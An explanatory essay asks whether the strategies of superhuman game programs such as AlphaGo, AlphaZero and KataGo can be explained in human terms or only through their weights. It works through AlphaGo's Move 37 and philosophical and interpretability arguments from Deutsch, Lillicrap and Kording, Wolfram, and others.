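# Can the winning strategy of a superhuman AI be explained in human terms, or only by its weights?

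## How a superhuman game player works and what there is to explain

AlphaGo, AlphaZero, KataGo and Leela Chess Zero are computer programs that play board games better than the best human players. DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, built AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero. KataGo, which plays Go, and Leela Chess Zero, which plays chess, are public projects with the same general design. Their programmers gave them the rules of the game and a procedure for learning, but no strategy. The strategy came from training and is stored in a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. Anyone can download KataGo and read all its weights, but reading them doesn't explain why it chooses a particular move.

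Older chess programs were easier to explain. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, scored a position. People chose features such as material, pawn structure, king safety and the pair of bishops. Stockfish measured each feature, multiplied it by a weight and added up the results. The features therefore partly explained, in terms chess players already used, why one position scored higher than another.

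According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Go is so subtle that no scientist found rules of thumb that worked, and the knowledge had to come from machine learning instead. Human experts were not much help either. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, says on Google Arts & Culture that top Go players often explain a move by saying that it "felt right".

### How AlphaZero picks a move

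AlphaZero has a network where Stockfish had the list. Silver and colleagues write it as

(**p**, v) = f_θ(s)

Here s is the position on the board and θ stands for all the weights together. The network takes in the position and outputs **p** and v. The first output, **p**, is a list of probabilities, one for each move, used as a first guess at which moves deserve attention. The second, v, is a number between −1 (a sure loss) and +1 (a sure win) that estimates how the game will end. In AlphaGo, two separate networks produced these outputs, the policy network and the value network. People still use those names, although AlphaZero has a single network with two outputs.

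Suppose White is to move in a chess position, and the network gives 40% to recapturing a pawn, 25% to castling, 2% to a knight sacrifice and the rest to other moves. Suppose also that v is +0.1, slightly better than even for White (all these numbers are invented). AlphaZero runs a tree search through possible continuations before it moves, rather than playing the recapture at once. Each pass of the search starts from the current position and follows one line of moves. At every step it picks the move with the best combination of few visits so far, a high probability from the network, and good values on earlier passes. At the end of the line, the network evaluates the position, and the search includes the result in the average for each move that led there.

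The early passes go mostly to the recapture, since the network gave it the highest probability, and they return values around +0.05. As visits to the recapture accumulate, the search tries other moves, eventually including the sacrifice. Suppose the positions after the sacrifice are valued at +0.4. The search then returns to it repeatedly. After a thousand passes, the sacrifice has 700 visits, the recapture 200 and castling 100. AlphaZero plays the sacrifice because it chooses the move with the most visits.

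AlphaZero searches selectively. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and did not lose a single game in a 100-game match between them, so most of its skill must lie in the network that guides the search and evaluates the positions it reaches.

The network gets its weights from self-play. They start out random, so at first **p** and v are noise. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, using the search for every move, and the training procedure then changes the weights so as to shrink this quantity:

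l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the forecast v with the result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. In the example, v was +0.1, so if White wins, z is +1 and the term is 0.81. The second term compares the network's first guess **p** with **π**, the search's final shares of visits. The network had put 2% on a move that received 70% of the visits, and the term is about 3.1 using natural logarithms. It would have been about 0.8 if **p** had matched **π** exactly. The last term discourages large weights. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the total. Silver and colleagues did this 700,000 times, with a batch of 4,096 positions each time, and in chess their program overtook Stockfish after four hours.

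The second term pulls the network's first guess towards whatever the search found. The next time a similar position comes up, the sacrifice might start at 10% instead of 2%. Over millions of games, the weights come to encode conclusions that once took a thousand passes of search. The network can then reach those conclusions without searching, but there is no record of how they got into the weights.

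### Two searches and a finished network

A program like this uses two kinds of search. Before play, training uses many games to search for settings of the weights that make the program play well. During play, tree search looks through possible moves from the current position on every turn, without changing the weights. People sometimes say that such a program finds its strategy by "a large search over parameters", which conflates the two.

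*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a blog essay by Bailey on the program's most famous move, shows why a training recipe should be distinguished from the strategy it produces. Bailey asks whether AlphaGo would play the move again. If that means training a new AlphaGo from scratch, Bailey's answer is clearly no. Chance enters training at several points, and self-play might never have tried moves of that kind, so the network would not have learned their value. If it means giving the same trained AlphaGo the same position, the only chance left is in how it plays. One training recipe can therefore produce different strategies, and a person who understands the recipe perfectly does not yet know which one it produced.

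Programmers wrote both searches, which are well understood and can be described in a few pages. The dispute is about the finished network, not the searches. Once training stops, the network's weights are fixed, and they determine **p** and v for every possible position.

Go has 10^170 possible positions, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe (Hassabis, 2026, *From games to biology and beyond*). Nobody could list a move for each, but the network covers them all with some millions of numbers. In that sense, the weights are already a drastic summary of the strategy. People disagree about whether there is a further summary that a person could hold in mind and that would still be true.

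### Move 37

The standard example comes from a game played in Seoul on 10 March 2016, the second in a five-game match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, a winner of eighteen world titles. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. *Language Has Two Parameters* (Robbins, 2026) describes the convention that AlphaGo broke. Stones on the third line from the edge secure territory, and stones on the fourth line project influence towards the middle. A shoulder hit, which is a stone placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to reduce the opponent's area, is a standard technique on those lines. Professionals considered a shoulder hit on the fifth line bad play, but AlphaGo played one on move 37.

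One of the commentators thought the move was a mistake. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion who had trained against AlphaGo, said that it was "not a human move". Lee had assumed that AlphaGo was merely a machine for calculating probabilities, but he says on Google DeepMind's page about the program that this move convinced him it was creative.

Google put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. According to Fan Hui's account on Google Arts & Culture, the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo could produce such an estimate because, unlike AlphaZero, it began with human games. DeepMind first trained its networks on 30 million moves by human experts, until they predicted the human move 57% of the time, and then used self-play, according to *AlphaGo*, Google's announcement of the program. The figure is therefore one program's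 estimate of how unlike human play the move was, not a measure of how good it was, although people who repeat it usually treat it as a measure of brilliance. Google gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win.

### Four requests for an explanation

Someone who asks for an explanation of move 37 might want to know how AlphaGo was able to play it. AlphaGo learned from human games, then from playing against itself, and it used tree search during the match. That explanation applies equally to every other move it made, so it doesn't show why AlphaGo chose move 37 in particular.

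Or the question might be why AlphaGo chose this move in this position. Here the place to look is the calculation itself: the probability that the policy network gave the move, the values that came back from the search, the visits. Those numbers would show how the move won out over its rivals. They would not show why the network rated the resulting positions as it did, and there the question starts again one level down. (Researchers who open up networks such as Leela Chess Zero's are trying to answer it at that level.)

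A stronger program, KataGo, gives a hint about the choice. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played exactly the same shoulder hit. KataGo's main developer says that a recent version of its network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. He concludes that the move has little to do with deep calculation and rests on a judgement about which kinds of position turn out well over the next fifty or a hundred moves. This is evidence about KataGo and may not apply to AlphaGo. AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, so if that estimate also guided its search, the search and the value network must have contributed more to the choice. Still, the KataGo evidence suggests that something in at least one network's weights favours the move before any search, and that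 a printout of the search would not show what it is.

A third request is for AlphaGo's general strategy, of which move 37 would be one instance. Google DeepMind (2017) conceded that AlphaGo's style is hard to encapsulate, but described it as "a spirit of flexibility and open-mindedness", a lack of preconceptions that lets the program find the most effective line of play. This may well be true, but it would fit any strong player with odd habits, and nobody could work out from it whether AlphaGo would play on the fifth line.

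Finally, one may ask why the strategy wins, or why this move was a good one, regardless of what went on inside the program. Most explanations that commentators have offered since 2016 answer this question. In *AlphaGo Don't Care*, written on the day of the game, Kierulf (2016) explained that the shoulder hit made sense of two earlier moves, 15 and 29, and that AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory in that area. A Go player can use these reasons, but Kierulf does not claim that they were part of AlphaGo's calculation.

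Hassabis calls the move decisive and a display of incredible foresight, because about a hundred moves afterwards the stone stood just where AlphaGo needed it to win. KataGo's developer disagrees, saying that by modern programs' evaluations the move hardly changed who was ahead, AlphaGo had other moves that were about as good, and Lee's reply was fine. The developer is probably right. A stone that stays on the board for a hundred moves will often turn out to be useful, which doesn't show that it decided the game, let alone that the program foresaw its use. But KataGo's evaluation is also only a number, which rates the move as good but not special without explaining why.

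People can copy part of a winning strategy without knowing why it wins. *The AI That Has Nothing to Learn From Humans* (Nextgov, October 2017) describes professional Go players doing this about a year and a half after the match. They had noticed that some versions of AlphaGo tended to invade early at the three-three point, deep in a corner that the opponent had already claimed, and they were trying the move in tournaments. No one fully understood how some of AlphaGo's tactics led to victory, and the professionals were not yet clearly winning with them, perhaps because they did not know how to follow the moves up.

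### Filan's challenge

In 2021 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, proposed the challenge of knowing everything about Go that the best Go program has learned. The best publicly available program was then KataGo. To meet the challenge, people must understand whichever program is best when they succeed, or one that is essentially as good. Filan thought that people who build far more capable networks need to understand the computation inside them, and that at present they basically do not. Go is a good exercise for this because some theory of the game already exists, and because a Go program has to plan as well as recognise patterns.

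He gave two tests. A person who had succeeded could predict what the program would do against a strategy that was new to it, such as mimic Go, in which one player keeps copying the other's moves, without trying it out. They could also write a new program that played just like the old one, without copying over all the numbers.

The tests are well chosen because they rule out two easy ways to cheat, predicting KataGo's reply by running KataGo and reproducing its play by copying its weights. Forbidding copied weights is not enough, though, since a new training run could produce a program about as strong without them, and the person who ran it would understand no more than before. Filan presumably requires that a person *write* the program, and that it play like the original, to rule this out. Neither test requires an explanation of why the strategy wins. In principle, somebody could predict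 every move and still be as puzzled by the strategy's success as the professionals were by the three-three invasion.

Filan also asked whether anyone can yet say what it means for a Go program to know something, and the replies ranged from "probably impossible" to proposals for a system that would explain any single move on request. The disagreement is between three positions. The first is that a strategy that wins so reliably must be organised in a way that people can discover and state in terms they understand. The second is that the weights may be the shortest true account of the strategy, so that any account brief enough for a person to grasp leaves out part of what makes it win. The third is that it is a mistake to wait for one explanation of the whole strategy, because explanations cover parts of it, and whether one is good enough depends on what someone wants it for.

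## The view that a winning strategy has an explanation people can grasp

People who hold this view accept that the weights determine every move. They think the strategy also has a higher-level explanation, and that people can understand it. These two claims need different arguments, because such an explanation might exist without anyone being able to understand it.

### Because 641 is prime

The clearest argument that such explanations exist is a thought experiment about dominoes. In *I Am a Strange Loop* (2007), Hofstadter imagines a huge network of dominoes, each with a spring that stands it up again shortly after it falls. Chains of dominoes can fork, join and loop, so they can carry signals, and enough of them can form a computer. This one tests whether a number is prime, meaning that no whole number except 1 and itself divides it. To enter a number, someone lines up that many dominoes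 in a reserved stretch. When the first domino in the network is tipped, one loop after another tries possible divisors. A particular stretch of dominoes falls if any of them divides the number and stays standing otherwise.

The input is 641. A bystander who doesn't know what the network is for points at a domino in that last stretch and asks why it never falls. One answer is that 641 is prime. Another is that the domino before it never falls, which is true but only moves the question back by one domino. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch (2011) follows this second answer back billions of steps to the domino that started everything, and learns only that no wave of falling dominoes ever reached the one in question, which the bystander could already see.

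Checking that 641 is prime takes nine divisions. Someone who knows that the network tests for primes can also predict, without running it again, that the domino will fall for 642 and stand for 643, whereas someone with only a complete list of which domino hit which during the first run would have to watch two more runs. Deutsch calls an explanation good when it is hard to vary. By that standard, "the domino stands because 641 is prime" is a good explanation. If "prime" is replaced with "odd", it fails, because 639 is odd and the domino falls for it. Google DeepMind's talk of AlphaGo's flexibility is easier to vary, because "boldness" or "patience" could replace "flexibility" with little loss.

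Hofstadter agrees with the reductionist that primality doesn't push any dominoes and that the ordinary laws of physics determine everything that happens. He compares the case to a car engine, whose designers work with the temperature and pressure of the gas and ignore the paths of some 10^23 molecules, because the piston would still move if those paths were all different. Deutsch goes further and holds that abstract things such as numbers and programs really exist and affect physical ones. The higher-level explanation is useful whether or not he is right. Deutsch also makes a small correction that matters for game programs, which is that the full explanation must include the physics too, because prime numbers are relevant to these dominoes only through the way they are arranged.

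He applies the same reasoning to chess. If your computer beats you, the program has beaten you, not the silicon atoms. The program was once in its programmers' brains, then perhaps in radio waves, and is now in your computer's memory. That history may explain how the program reached you, but the knowledge in the program and in you explains why it won.

AlphaZero's programmers never had its strategy in mind, so comparing it with a designed machine needs some care. Suppose that nobody designed the domino network, and that a machine instead rearranged the dominoes at random and kept every change that gave more right answers for the numbers from 8 to 100. It might end up with a network that tries only 2, 3, 5 and 7 as divisors, which is enough to get every number from 8 to 120 right. Given 641, this network would leave the domino standing because none of those four numbers divides 641. Its being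 prime would be the wrong explanation, since the domino would also stand for 121, which is 11 × 11. The right explanation is still a higher-level one and far better than a list of collisions, but nobody could have found it just by noticing how often the network was right. The machine might also have ended up with a tangle of special cases that has no short summary.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that a pattern in data is real, and not merely read into it by people, if it allows a description that is shorter than a full listing and still predicts the data. The description may make some mistakes, since tolerating a few can make it much shorter. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. A computer built out of these cells can play chess. An observer could predict its moves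 by applying the rule to every cell, over and over, but one who recognises that it is playing chess can usually predict the move with a tiny fraction of the work, by considering what a good player would do in that position.

This shortcut depends on the observer being about as good at chess as the program. Knowing that AlphaZero "will find a very good move" lets people predict that it will win and that it will take an undefended queen, but not which move it will make when they can't find the very good move themselves. A description in terms of goals therefore passes Dennett's test for game results and obvious moves, but fails it for the moves that make the program superhuman. An explanation of the strategy would have to include some of what AlphaZero has learned about which moves are good, in terms a person can use.

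Dennett also says that a pattern is real whether or not anyone comes up with the shorter description. His test can support the claim that a higher-level explanation exists, but not that people will find it or could follow it.

### Universal explainers

Deutsch uses "people" to mean any beings that can create explanations, whatever their biology, and he thinks they can understand anything that can be explained. He is arguing against the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack speed or memory, tools can make up for it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries and computers do now. He holds that brains and computers are already universal in the range of computations they can carry out. If our brains lack something that no tool could supply, then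 Rees is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

Near the end of the book, Deutsch concludes that artificial scientists and mathematicians will never use concepts or arguments that humans are inherently incapable of understanding. A reader quoted the passage in the comments on *Scott Aaronson on AI safety* (2022), a blog post by the mathematician Olle Häggström.

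Deutsch treats chess programs differently because he doesn't count them as minds. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), an interview with a Dutch research organisation, he says that a human champion can write a book about how he or she won. A program that beats the champion can't, because it doesn't know what it has done and only followed a set of rules. Asked whether AI could explain itself at a level people understand, Deutsch says yes, and imagines a program that reports a cancer diagnosis together with the X-ray it used and what it detected there. He doesn't think this would bring the program closer to general intelligence. He says that when a program seems to find a pattern by itself, the programmer has put the knowledge in beforehand, though perhaps not deliberately. That may fairly describe the 2016 Stockfish, with its hand-picked features, but it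 fits AlphaZero poorly, because the programmers did not have most of its knowledge of Go and so could hardly have put it in.

People might write the book even if the program can't. Deutsch thinks that genes hold knowledge but not explanations, yet biologists explain what genes do. He quotes Richard Dawkins's remark that a knowledgeable zoologist with an animal's complete genome should, in theory, be able to reconstruct the environment in which its ancestors lived. Deutsch adds that the zoologist could recover only the features that had exerted selection pressure. Similarly, wins and losses in training shaped a Go network's weights, so a sufficiently knowledgeable reader should, in theory, be able to recover from them the facts about Go that affected results. The difficulty in both cases is acquiring enough knowledge to do this.

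Häggström dismisses the argument from universality in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). He grants for the sake of argument that human intelligence has universal reach, but points out that people still have plenty of shortcomings and that nothing in Deutsch's theory prevents robots from defeating them. In the comments on his blog, he adds that if being a universal explainer protected humanity from an army of robots, it would also protect him from losing at chess to Magnus Carlsen. The reader he was answering replied that Deutsch never argued that people could not be wiped out.

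The Carlsen example is a strong objection to Deutsch's further claim that humans and AIs will be equal "in every important sense", but a much weaker one to the claim that people could understand a superhuman strategy. After beating Häggström, Carlsen could go through the game with him and explain why he lost. Häggström would still lose the next game, however well he followed the explanation. Either Carlsen's explanation leaves out a good part of what makes him win, or a person can understand a strategy without being able to carry it out, and probably both are true.

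### Explanations that are too long

A more damaging objection is that a computer is fully universal only if its memory is unlimited, and human memory is limited. People also can't wipe a brain and load something else into it. If a theory has too many parts for a person to keep track of, that person can't really entertain it, so a difference in quantity becomes a limit on what they can think.

Deutsch would let this person use a pencil, but it is not clear that a pencil helps with a game network. Suppose that a network has ten million weights and that evaluating a position takes one multiplication for each (real networks need far more). Somebody who did one multiplication a second, day and night, would have **p** and v in just under four months. They would then know which move the network prefers, but not why. Filan's first test also rules out this kind of prediction, because it amounts to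 running the program very slowly.

Deutsch needs to show that people can understand anything, which doesn't follow from their being able to compute anything. The other half of his argument doesn't show it either. He thinks that accepting any limit that tools can't remove means claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, but an explanation could exist and simply be too long. Suppose the shortest accurate account of a Go strategy fills a million pages, and a professional could follow any one of them. The strategy would have an explanation and involve nothing supernatural, but no person could hold the whole explanation in mind.

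One reply is that people could be changed until they can grasp the explanation. Deutsch says that people could alter their own bodies if progress ever required it, and a better memory would be no different in principle from a better telescope. If the added memory worked so closely with the rest of the brain that a person could think with it, rather than look things up in it, that person might be able to hold the million pages in mind. That may be right, but it changes the claim to one about future, enhanced people, who might be no more able to explain the strategy to people today than an adult can explain calculus to a five-year-old.

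A better reply, which needs no new hardware, is that the length of an explanation depends on the concepts its audience already has. The four words "Because 641 is prime" are enough for someone who knows about primes, but someone who had never learned multiplication would need a chapter. Hofstadter remarks that people can't talk about the world without losing information, and that they can understand it only by simplifying drastically. Go players simplify all the time. "Shoulder hit", for example, stands for a placement, its purpose and a good deal of experience about when it works. If somebody found the right concepts, the million pages might shrink to a few hundred, and readers could learn the concepts one at a time.

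Whether the explanation could be made short enough for people to grasp depends on which concepts the network relies on and whether people can learn them, so no argument about universality can show that it could.

### Alien concepts

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) directly address the question of a network's concepts. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain neural networks by finding the causes of their behaviour inside them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that some networks generalise, or do well on inputs they did not meet in training. This is possible only if the training data has some structure, by which they mean that it can be compressed. The motion of a pendulum has structure because an equation and a starting point can replace a long table of positions. Networks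 can memorise random data, but they can't generalise from it because it has no such structure.

A network that generalises must therefore have picked up some of the structure in its data. On this view, its steps from input to output amount to an implicit explanation of how it reaches its answers. Researchers can try to extract that explanation, and can check their own account against the network step by step instead of inventing a story that merely fits the outputs.

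AlphaZero generalises to positions it did not see in training. It trained on fewer than three billion chess positions, counting repeats, and a game between strong players soon reaches one that was not among them. So its weights have captured some of the structure of chess. But this doesn't show that the structure is simple, since the network needs millions of numbers to capture it. Even a short description could be hard to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original file but generally no easier to understand, and they accept that some networks rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

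They think a mismatch of concepts could defeat the whole project. They write C_M for the set of concepts the machine has and C_H for the set people have. If all of C_M lies inside C_H, people already have every concept they need. More probably, some of the machine's concepts lie outside C_H, and people could learn many of these with effort and a good explanation, as beginners at Go learn what a shoulder hit is. Grandmasters have learned to use a few of AlphaZero's chess concepts. They call the remaining concepts alien and write them as C_A. The machine relies on these, but people couldn't understand them with any amount of help. Whatever makes KataGo's network favour the shoulder hit on move 37 could be a concept that Go players already have, one they could learn, or an alien one.

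They conjecture that alien concepts will not be a serious obstacle, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. It applies to any intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge and belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". In the strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such an intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. In the weak form, they can understand most of it. People can learn whatever machines discover if the principle holds, but otherwise they may come to live in a world built on knowledge that no human has.

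Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer this principle as a conjecture and say that they give no arguments for its truth. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless at least the weak form is true, so researchers should consider changing direction if someone refutes it. This is a good reason to find out whether the principle is true, but it isn't evidence that it is.

The conjecture is also unfinished, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of an explanatory complexity class to future work. In the theory of computation, any universal machine can simulate any other, and they hope that some intelligences are universal explainers in a comparable sense. They follow Deutsch here and face the same difficulty, which is that someone can simulate a network without understanding it, as the person who spent four months on multiplications did. But Deutsch denies that existing programs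 create explanatory knowledge, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that at least some generalising networks contain it implicitly. If Deutsch is right about AlphaZero, their principle as worded may not apply to it, and could be true even if AlphaZero's strategy stayed obscure.

The question would be hard to settle by experiment. Each machine concept that people learn is only weak evidence for this view, because researchers will tend to succeed first with the concepts that are easiest to teach. When people fail to learn a concept, it may be beyond human understanding, or the teaching may have been poor.

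The word "most" in the weak form causes a problem when the subject is a winning strategy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that one might measure it by how much of the variation in a network's behaviour people can explain. Suppose somebody can explain 95% of AlphaZero's moves. These would include the recaptures, ordinary developing moves and obvious defences, most of which a good club player would also have found. Much of what makes AlphaZero superhuman might lie in the other 5%. The explanation could then satisfy the weak principle and still leave out why AlphaZero beats everyone, so people who expect to understand the winning strategy need something closer to the strong form.

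## The view that the weights are the shortest account there is

People who hold this view doubt that there are any concepts that would make the explanation short. They think a strategy for Go consists of an enormous number of small facts about which positions turn out well, and that the weights already encode those facts about as briefly as possible.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) make this case most fully in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* Timothy Lillicrap helped build AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, and Konrad Kording is a neuroscientist. They are mainly interested in brains and treat artificial networks as the easier case, since researchers can read every number in a network and run any experiment on it. Even so, they say that nobody they know can explain how a Go network chooses one move over another except by pointing at the weights.

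### Rules for tic-tac-toe and rules for Go

Lillicrap and Kording argue that people need a compact description of a system to understand it meaningfully. They allow that humans or other beings may some day reason well about things that have no compact description, but they think nobody has managed it so far. They also argue that with a good enough description of a Go network, a programmer could write a strong network directly instead of training one. This is close to Filan's second test, which requires a new program that plays like the old one without copying its numbers.

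Tic-tac-toe has a compact description. There are 255,168 possible games, but Lillicrap and Kording say a player needs only three rules to be unbeatable. They don't list the rules, and three looks too few. The obvious candidates are to complete a line if you can, block your opponent's line if you must, and otherwise take the centre, a corner or a side, in that order of preference. Suppose Ben follows these rules and Ann opens in a corner. Ben takes the centre, and Ann takes the opposite corner. Ben has nothing to complete or block, so he takes a third corner. Ann takes the last one, which blocks Ben's line and threatens two lines of her own. Ben can block only one, so he loses.

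Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 tic-tac-toe program used eight rules, in order of priority. It won if it could, then blocked the opponent's win, then created a double threat, then prevented the opponent's double threat. After that it preferred the centre, then the corner opposite the opponent's, then any corner, then any side. Putting more into each rule could reduce the number to three. The single rule "never make a move that lets your opponent force a win" would be enough, but to follow it a player would have to work through the rest of the game. The number of rules is therefore informative only if each one is easy to apply. This qualification weakens the argument only slightly, because eight easy rules are still very few for a quarter of a million possible games.

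Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody knows a compact way to express how good a Go position is. They imagine the rules of good play as a list and claim that it is heavy-tailed, meaning that after a person has learned any small number of rules, the remaining ones still contain a lot of information about how to play better. The thousandth rule might still help a Go player win, whereas eight rules are enough for tic-tac-toe. They concede that nobody can know how long the list for Go is. Their evidence for the heavy tail is that people have long tried to distil the game into instruction books, mostly without success.

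They also appeal to the size of the game. Even counting only reasonably probable games, they suggest, there are about 10^1600. A piece of knowledge that ruled out half would leave about 10^1599.7, so a player would need more than 5,000 such pieces to narrow the possibilities down to one game. But a large number of games doesn't by itself require a long explanation, because a short rule can cover many cases. The definition of a prime fits on one line and applies to infinitely many whole numbers. A rule can also apply on every turn. In the 800-move games that this estimate assumes, a rule that halved one player's options each turn would cut the number of games by a factor of about 10^120. The argument therefore depends on the heavy tail, and the evidence for the heavy tail is mostly the record of people who tried to write the rules down.

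### A hundred small reasons

One reply to Filan's challenge suggests what a heavy tail might look like inside a network. Much of the knowledge in a Go program could be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features, used to predict who will win. The numbers that multiply the features need not follow any simpler rule. It might just be a mathematical fact that these numbers predict best.

A smaller sum shows how this would affect explanations. Suppose that a program is choosing between moves A and B, and that the positions they lead to differ in 100 features. Each difference is worth 0.01, and 56 favour A while 44 favour B. The program plays A, which is ahead by 0.12. No single term is the reason, because A would still be ahead if any eleven of the 56 vanished. Someone could truthfully list ten reasons for playing A, but could also list ten equally good reasons for playing B.

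Learning more of the terms helps only gradually. A person who knew ten of the hundred, picked at random, would favour A 53% of the time and B 23%, and would otherwise see a tie. With fifty terms, they would favour A about 84% of the time. The 2016 Stockfish also added up weighted features, but a lost queen outweighed nearly everything else in its sum, so people could often say what had decided the matter.

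The example treats the terms as unrelated, which may be unrealistic. If thirty of the 56 terms for A each measured something about the safety of the same group of stones, then "A makes that group safe" would replace thirty terms with one, and most Go players would accept it as the reason. The coefficients would also have at least one pattern. A Go position means the same thing when rotated or reflected, so the coefficients should be equal in groups of up to eight, which could reduce the 20,000 to not much more than 2,500 distinct values. The reply to Filan was only a suggestion about how KataGo might work, but it does show that a strategy could win reliably without reasons of the kind people look for.

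### The recipe and the product

Lillicrap and Kording do think that people understand the recipe that produces these networks. The recipe consists of the architecture (how the parts of the network connect), the objective (the quantity that training tries to shrink) and the learning rule (how each step changes the weights). It is compact, and people can vary it and use it on new problems, as DeepMind did when it applied AlphaZero to chess, shogi and Go.

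On this view, the weights are harder to understand because most of the information in them comes from data about a world full of peculiarities. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. These facts don't follow from any principle, so anything that knows them has to store each one separately.

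Balloons are a poor guide to Go, though, because everything about good play in Go follows from a short set of rules, and AlphaZero learned it without human games. Anyone who had the program's code and the number that started its random number generator could in principle repeat the training and get exactly the same weights, as long as the computers did every step in the same order. Taken literally, then, the claim that the weights are the shortest account of AlphaZero's strategy is false, because the code and that number leave nothing out and would take up far less space.

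The training recipe wouldn't help anyone understand the strategy, because a person would have to carry out the whole training to use it to find out what AlphaZero does in a given position. A description can therefore be short and complete and still explain very little. A more defensible claim is that no short account would let people work out what the network will do, or why, with much less effort than it takes to run it.

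### Computations that happen to work

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, argues for something like this view in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). He calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it does is to go through its steps. The swing of a pendulum is reducible, because an equation directly gives its position an hour from now. Wolfram thinks training typically produces networks that rely on irreducible processes.

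Wolfram's evidence comes from models small enough to draw. One is a grid of black and white cells, where each cell follows one of two rules that set its colour from the colours of the nearest cells in the row above. The first row has a single black cell, and the task is to choose which rule each cell follows so that the pattern survives for exactly 50 steps. Wolfram's program changes one cell's rule at random, keeps the change unless it makes things worse, and repeats. It easily finds a solution. Different runs find different solutions, and most of them look like complicated behaviour that just happens to last for 50 steps.

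A person can solve the same problem by putting a single cell with the second rule in the right place, but the random changes normally don't lead to that solution. Similarly, there might be a simple way to play Go at a superhuman level that no trained network uses. Describing it would explain how to win at Go without correctly explaining how KataGo wins.

Wolfram compares training to building a wall out of whatever stones are lying around. The wall has its pattern because those stones happened to be there. People can trace each step of a trained network, he says, but they can't expect "a global human-level explanation" of what it does. In his view, engineers could restrict machine learning to reducible processes, which people could understand, but he doubts that it would then be as successful as it is now.

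Wolfram does not prove that these grids are irreducible, but he expects them to be because they look complicated and he has found irreducibility in many similar systems. The 50-step task is also an odd stand-in for Go, because it has only one starting pattern and so doesn't reward a general method. AlphaZero needs a general method, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument about generalisation applies to it. Wolfram trained another grid to compute a mathematical function, but it generalised much less well than AlphaZero does. On starting patterns that were not in the training set, the most common result was a meaningless blank row, and the next most common were the function's usual values.

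He acknowledges, however, that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, which are regularities that allow a shortcut. He thinks the laws of nature are regularities of this kind, but he is unsure whether the pockets in trained networks would tell people anything they care about. For a Go network, that depends on how much of its playing strength these regularities explain, and studying grids of coloured cells can't show how much.

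### What a short account leaves out

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that the size of large AI models in general makes a short explanation of them unlikely. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, while people want an explanation they can hold in mind, ideally about a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably make the model thousands of times smaller, and would not have needed such a complex system in the first place. Game networks are smaller, but one with ten million weights of four bytes each still takes up 40 megabytes, about 40,000 times as much as a one-kilobyte paragraph.

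This inference has two weaknesses. An explanation can be much shorter than the machine it explains, as "because 641 is prime" is for Hofstadter's dominoes. Trained networks are also often larger than they need to be. Lindsay (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*, mentions networks that work just as well with a fraction of their weights, and a study in which researchers could guess up to 95% of the weights from the remaining 5%. Lindsay takes this as a sign that more condensed descriptions exist, which people might find easier to understand. Those descriptions could still be very long, since 5% of ten million weights is half a million numbers. Lillicrap and Kording had already reported that researchers could shrink certain image-recognition networks to about 100,000 numbers, and that people still could not understand them.

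Hendrycks and Hiscott also worry about what a summary leaves out. Much of a model's complexity deals with cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer. A short account will cover the ordinary cases but miss the exceptions, which are often where an AI system does harm. In chess and Go, the exceptions may be where the best programs beat the others. Lillicrap and Kording similarly say that simplified systems tend to perform poorly in complex domains.

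A simplified account can still be very useful. The 2016 version of Stockfish used hand-picked features and was far stronger than any human player, because its search made up for much of what the features missed. So a program can play superhuman chess with an evaluation that people can read. But AlphaZero beat Stockfish, so Stockfish's features can't explain what AlphaZero does better. A short account may explain how a program beats people without explaining how it beats the next-best program. For Go, nobody had found features that could explain even how a program beats people.

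The rest of Hendrycks and Hiscott's case consists of disappointing results. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter most to a network, but a 2020 study found that they barely changed when researchers replaced parts of the network with random values. A single neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different set of texts. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one skill in a model called Chinchilla, but the group of neurons they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders break down a network's activity into a small number of active features. DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025 after disappointing results, including doing worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

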